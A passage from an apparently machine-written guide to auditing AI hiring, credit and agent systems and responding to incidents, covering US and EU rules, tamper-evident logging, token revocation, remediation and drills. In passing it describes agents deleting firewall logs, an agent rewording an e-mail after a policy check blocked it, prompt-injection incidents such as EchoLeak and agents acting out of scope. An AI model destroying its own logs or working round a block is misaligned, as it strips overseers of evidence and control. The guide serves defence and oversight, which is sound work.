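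Without the audits published under the law, neither Gerchick and colleagues nor the Comptroller would have had much to examine. But the compulsory audit gives applicants little protection, because a company can decide for itself whether it is covered, the audit can use other companies' data, and there is no effective inspector. Illinois has taken a more direct approach, under which an employer can't comply just by publishing a bad ratio. Since January 2026 its law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required notice, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

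A company that buys a hiring engine can ask for more than Local Law 144 requires. It can request impact ratios calculated from its own applicants, separately for each kind of job and at the cut-off it actually uses, along with the number of applicants whose demographic category is unknown and the version of the tool tested.

### What US bank regulators expect

Banks have validated their models for longer than most employers have. From 2011 they followed a Federal Reserve letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the guidance on effective challenge and outcomes analysis. The new guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of law that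 result from badly managed models.

SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI from its scope because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance covers a conventional statistical model that scores loan applications, but not an LLM that reads the same applications and recommends the same loans, even though an outsider can manipulate the LLM more easily. The Federal Reserve adds that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for whatever the guidance leaves out, so the exclusion is not a reason to skip validation.

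The gap may not last. The OCC, which regulates national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC (2026) has also written a framework for its examiners on banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". The framework covers agents in lending, payments and fraud detection, with sections on testing, auditability and internal audit.

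In the meantime, regulators have begun to raise AI in routine bank examinations, as *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported in June, citing Reuters. In September, the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners to use, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank that can trace 59 randomly chosen payments will find such questions much easier to answer than one that has only a policy to show.

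### The EU's duties for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act will require much of this evidence, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include engines that screen job applicants or judge whether a person is creditworthy. Most invoice agents and file assistants are not in that class, nor are systems that detect financial fraud.

Three articles of the EU AI Act matter most to an auditor. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. Article 15 requires it to withstand attempts by outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance, including through manipulated inputs and corrupted training data. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and keep the logs under the deployer's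 control for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers before using such a system on them.

None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review reported that the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, such as machinery. Most systems already in service when the duties begin will be exempt until someone significantly changes their design. A company could therefore run today's hiring engine for years without having to produce this evidence.

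Under the Act, suppliers of hiring and credit systems assess their own compliance, so an employer who wants an independent audit will have to commission one.

Keeping logs for six months may also be too short. Anthropic took longer than that to discover an intrusion by one of its models, and a company that had deleted its logs after six months could not have reconstructed it. Where a system pays money or rejects people, the organisation should keep the logs for at least as long as someone could still dispute the result. If a supplier holds the logs, the contract has to require the supplier to keep them for that long.

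## Detecting, stopping and recovering from an incident

Between audits, a company depends on somebody noticing that a system is doing harm, stopping it and working out what it did. They need a log designed before the incident, because information the system didn't record usually can't be recovered.

### What a log entry has to hold

OpenAI recommends recording at least who started the work, the agent and its task, the action and its destination, any approval, and what changed as a result. In this invented example, a thief has copied the access token of a sales report agent that can export customer records. The customer database writes the following entry.

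| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 3 November 2026, 14:02 to 14:12, still running |
| Who asked | Jonas Weber, regional sales manager |
| Agent | Sales report agent |
| Task | No. 8812, weekly sales summary for the northern region |
| Action | Export of customer records for all regions, with names and e-mail addresses |
| Destination | A computer that has never contacted the database before |
| Permission and approval | Valid token for task 8812; no human approval |
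| Result | 30,000 records sent |

The thief is using the agent's trusted identity, so Weber, the agent and the task are all genuine. A tool that only checks whether this agent may export records will not detect the theft. Comparing the fields reveals it, because a summary for one region does not need every customer's e-mail address or a new destination.

Comparing two logs would also expose this export, because the thief made it from another computer and the software that runs the agent has no record of it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to check agents' reports against system logs.

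*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing field can make a log useless for a particular question. If a company requires approval for exports of more than 1,000 records, but the log omits the number of records, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule. Logging more exports in the same way would not help. A company can therefore test its log design by checking whether the log includes the fields needed for each of its written rules.

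The log should also include failed and blocked attempts. In an example from Nian and colleagues, an agent tries to send an e-mail and a policy check blocks it. The agent then rewords the message, and a person approves the second attempt. A log of only completed actions would include the approved e-mail but not the blocked attempt.

### Keeping the agent away from its own logs

An agent that can write to its own log can destroy the evidence of what it did, either on an attacker's instructions or during cleanup, as when the patching agent deleted firewall logs. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, thenote.app's summary of Google's advisory, describes a 2025 campaign against users of Drift, a sales chatbot, in which thieves also tried to destroy evidence. They deleted the database jobs they had run, but the logs survived.

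Nian and colleagues rank the protection of a log on four levels.

- With no protection, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed.
- In an append-only log, nobody can delete or reorder entries.
- In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.
- In a signed log, a secret key also marks the entries, so an outsider can check them without trusting the system that produced them.

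Someone who controls a hash-chained log could change an entry and recalculate all the later fingerprints, but could not forge the signatures without the key. They could also delete the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is still valid, so the company should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system. The service that carries out an action should write the log entry, because an agent that writes its own could record something false, and the false entry would still have a valid signature.

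This protection adds little delay. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds per tool call for a program that checks each call against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record. An LLM typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

Recovering evidence works much less well without logs. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides statistical signals in the text each agent writes, so that investigators can later tell which agent wrote what. After the researchers removed all the agents' identifiers, the method identified the right agent 21% to 25% of the time, compared with at most about 4% for other methods. The method has to be in place before the incident, and it cannot show whether an agent broke a rule.

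### The privacy cost of full logging

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and for longer if an investigation needs them, even though complete logs contain a lot of private material. OpenAI prefers to keep references and details of decisions, and to minimise or redact sensitive content.

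The complete log is more useful than a redacted one when a hostile sentence in a document caused the incident, because redaction may remove that sentence. A reference to the document is enough only if the company also keeps the version the agent read. The log also has to last until somebody discovers the incident, and Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic default of keeping inputs and outputs for only 30 days.

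A reasonable compromise is to keep full text longest for agents that handle money or sensitive records, and to stop automatic deletion as soon as an alert involves one of these agents. The company should also record who reads the logs. A log entry should identify a token by a reference number and never contain the token itself, because anyone who can read the log could then use the token.

### How quickly organisations notice

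Enterprise Management Associates, a research and consulting firm, surveyed 202 IT and security decision-makers for its August 2026 report *Agents Without Guardrails*. Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, paid for the survey. Respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents. TechInformed reports that 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access, made up of 29% who reported a measurable impact and 36% who reported a near miss. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) presents the two smaller figures as shares of the 65%, which would cut the share with a measurable impact to about 19% of the sample.

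Respondents also said how quickly they could deal with such an action. The first two figures come from Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), and the others from SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control*.

| Response to an out-of-scope action | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Detect and contain it automatically within minutes | 32.2% |
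| Need hours and manual steps | 54.5% |
| Would find it at a scheduled review | 8% |
| Would know only after measurable impact | 4% |

In addition, 46% could not "easily and completely" produce a record of everything a particular agent had done in the past 30 days. Some could presumably produce an incomplete record, or a complete one with a lot of work.

The 65% is not a rate of serious harm, because the report does not break down the impacts by type or severity, and an agent can exceed its scope in trivial ways. The figure may also miss some cases, since an organisation that cannot trace its agents' actions may not know that one exceeded its scope. The response times are the respondents' own estimates, and people tend to overestimate controls they have never tested. Cequence benefits from alarming results, but that would not explain why a third of respondents claimed to have the fast, automatic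 response it sells.

### Why stopping an agent does not revoke its access

Stopping an agent ends its work, while revoking its access makes services refuse its credentials. OpenAI treats the two as separate operations because neither guarantees the other. A token that a service has already received may stay valid after the agent stops, and a running job may continue after somebody revokes the token.

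In the sales report case, suppose the token is valid for 60 minutes and the thief starts using it immediately, exporting 50 records a second. Staff notice after ten minutes, when the thief has 30,000 records. If they revoke the token and the database refuses it at once, the thief gets no more. If they only stop the agent, the thief can use the copied token for the remaining 50 minutes and take another 150,000 records, for a total of 180,000.

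The table varies the response. All the figures are invented.

| Response | Export lasts | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Database suspends the token automatically at 1,000 records | 20 seconds | 1,000 |
| Token expires after five minutes, and nobody notices the theft | 5 minutes | 15,000 |
| Staff revoke the token after ten minutes | 10 minutes | 30,000 |
| The same, but the database takes five minutes to apply the change | 15 minutes | 45,000 |
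| Staff stop only the agent | 60 minutes | 180,000 |
| Token never expires, and staff revoke it after two hours | 2 hours | 360,000 |

A team that uses short-lived tokens and never notices a theft loses half as many records as a team that revokes a stolen hour-long token after ten minutes, provided the thief cannot obtain a new token. The automatic limit reduces the loss further, but it will sometimes stop legitimate work. Delaying a sales report by an hour is worth it to avoid such a loss, but suspending a payroll agent on payday might not be.

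The Drift thefts show the same problem on a large scale. The Drift chatbot held tokens that opened its business customers' accounts at Salesforce, a service for storing customer records. Thieves stole the tokens and copied data from at least 8 to 18 August 2025. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected, according to CyberScoop. Switching off the chatbot alone would not have cancelled the tokens, so the companies involved revoked them and disabled or withdrew the connections that used them, as Wiz's *compromised salesloft drift tokens enable data theft across integrations* describes. Customers also had to replace any passwords and cloud keys that the thieves found in the stolen records, because these steps did not cancel them.

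The token may also belong to a product the company never bought. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up for Context's AI office product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a Context customer, but an intruder who had breached Context appears to have used a stolen token to enter Vercel's Google Workspace. The response team therefore needs the company's list of connector grants, because a list of suppliers would not have included Context.

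### The response, in order

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. The six steps below include separate ones for investigating the incident and notifying other people. Some steps overlap in practice, and a legal deadline may start to run before the investigation is complete.

1. Stop. End the task, any jobs it has started in other services, and any scheduler that would restart it. The person on duty should be able to do this without asking permission. OpenAI advises removing the narrowest risky capability, which keeps useful work going, but if nobody knows which capability is at fault, the whole agent should stop. Keep the machine and its memory for the investigators.

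2. Contain. Revoke the tokens, block the destination and replace any keys the system could read. Then try the old token from a safe computer, because a message saying "revoked" does not prove that the database refuses it. Check whether other agents use the same tool, prompt or credentials.

3. Establish what changed. Start with the records of the affected service, such as the database or the bank, and work back to the agent. Separate the attempts that a control blocked from the actions that took effect, and judge the severity by the second group. An LLM can help to read the logs, but they may contain the hostile text that caused the incident, so that LLM should have no power to change anything. If a supplier hosts the system, ask it for the model version, the full input and any recent changes. Ezell and colleagues found that the public accounts of EchoLeak, the attack on Microsoft's Copilot,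 left out much of what an investigator would need to explain why the model complied.

4. Repair. Restore deleted data, recall payments and correct altered records. Remove hostile text from the agent's stored memory and from shared files, or the next task may start the incident again. The agent that caused the damage should not repair it. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make things worse by taking further actions based on its first mistake.

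5. Notify. Tell the people affected, any business partners at risk and the regulators that the law requires. The company's lawyers should put the deadlines in the plan beforehand, because some are short. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, as adopted in 2016, generally allows 72 hours after an organisation becomes aware of a breach of personal data. The notice should say what was at risk, during which dates, and what the recipient should do. On 20 August 2025, the company behind Drift told customers to reconnect the chatbot, which would cancel their old tokens, but did not say that anyone had stolen them, Krebs on Security (2025) reports. Google's warning about the thefts came six days later. A customer who read only the first notice would have had little reason to look for stolen data.

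6. Change the control. Replay the incident in a copy of the system to confirm that the new control stops it, then try a variation, such as the same export through another route. Someone named in the plan should decide when the agent may restart, and with which permissions.

OpenAI would limit automated responses to containment actions people have approved in advance, and leave material or ambiguous incidents to human judgement. The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. Suspending one token when it reaches 1,000 records fits both recommendations, because the action is narrow and reversible.

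### Redoing past decisions

Stopping a decision engine protects future applicants but does not help those it has already rejected. Most of them will not complain, because they do not know that anything went wrong, so the company has to find them.

In an invented case, someone changes a hiring engine's system prompt without approval, and the company finds out six weeks later. The case would unfold roughly as follows.

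1. Send new applications to human reviewers, and hold any rejections that have not gone out.
2. Use the prompt's version history to date the change, then list every decision since. There are 6,000.
3. Score those applications again with the approved prompt and the same version of the model. The result changes for 540 people, of whom 450 go from rejection to a pass and 90 from a pass to rejection.
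4. Score 1,000 applications from before the change again, as a comparison. The result changes for 20 of them, or 2%, because an LLM can give different scores to identical text. About 120 of the 540 changes are therefore probably random.
5. Have people review all 450 rejections, since nobody can tell which of the changes are random. At 20 minutes each, this takes 150 hours.
6. Write to everyone whose rejection the reviewers overturn. If the job is still open, the applicant rejoins the process. If it is not, the company can offer an interview for the next similar job.

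The 90 people who passed need more care, because they did nothing wrong and some may already have a job offer. The company should check the facts in their applications and should not withdraw an offer because of a new score. As with flagged applications, all 6,000 decisions should stay out of the training data until the review is finished.

A lender can follow the same steps, but a new decision may not undo the harm. Someone it wrongly refused may have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere, so the lender may owe them compensation as well as an apology. If it wrongly approved loans, it cannot simply cancel the contracts, but it can contact borrowers who may struggle to repay.

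This works only if the company kept the applications, the scores, the cut-off and the versions in use. If the supplier has retired the model, nobody can repeat the scoring, and people may have to review thousands of rejections by hand. Some faults have no known start date. A hidden-text trick discovered today may have worked for years, so the company has to search all the applications it still holds. If privacy rules required it to delete older ones, it cannot identify everyone affected and might have to publish a general notice instead.

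### A drill

OpenAI recommends running response drills before giving an agent broad autonomy, including one that simulates a compromised capability and one that simulates an attempted transfer of sensitive data. A drill based on the sales report case can cover both.

The organiser sets up a copy of the system with invented customers and connects it to the real alerts. One evening, without warning the staff on duty, the organiser copies the test agent's token to another computer and starts an export. The organiser then notes when the first alert appears, when a person reads it, when the agent stops and when the database rejects the token. After the team declares the incident over, the organiser tries the token again and asks how many records left the system and whose they were.

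The company should decide before an incident how quickly its team must be able to stop one. If it could tolerate losing 10,000 records, and the export runs at 50 a second, the team has 200 seconds. Very few teams could read an alert, understand it and revoke a token in that time, so the company needs an automatic limit or a slower maximum export rate. At five records a second, the team would have about 33 minutes.

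These results show that a team is not ready.

| Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The organiser has to tell the team about the export | No alert, or one that nobody reads, like the e-mails Knight Capital's staff ignored |
| The copied token works after the all-clear | The team stopped the agent but did not revoke its access |
| The agent starts again by itself | Nobody stopped the scheduler |
| The team has to wait for one colleague to wake up | Only one person can revoke access |
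| The team's count of lost records is wrong | The log lacks a field, or the team relied on the agent's own account |
| Two managers each think the other may approve a restart | The plan names nobody |

A decision engine needs a different drill. The organiser changes the cut-off in a copy of the hiring engine, runs a month of old applications through it and keeps a private list of the people whose results changed. The team then has to find the change, work out when it was made and produce the same list. If the team misses 30 of the 200 people on the list, those 30 would have stayed rejected in a real incident.

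If a supplier hosts the system, the drill should also include a call to the supplier's emergency contact at night. A team that fails any of these tests should limit the agent to work that a person checks before it takes effect, fix the cause, and repeat the drill with a different token at a different hour.
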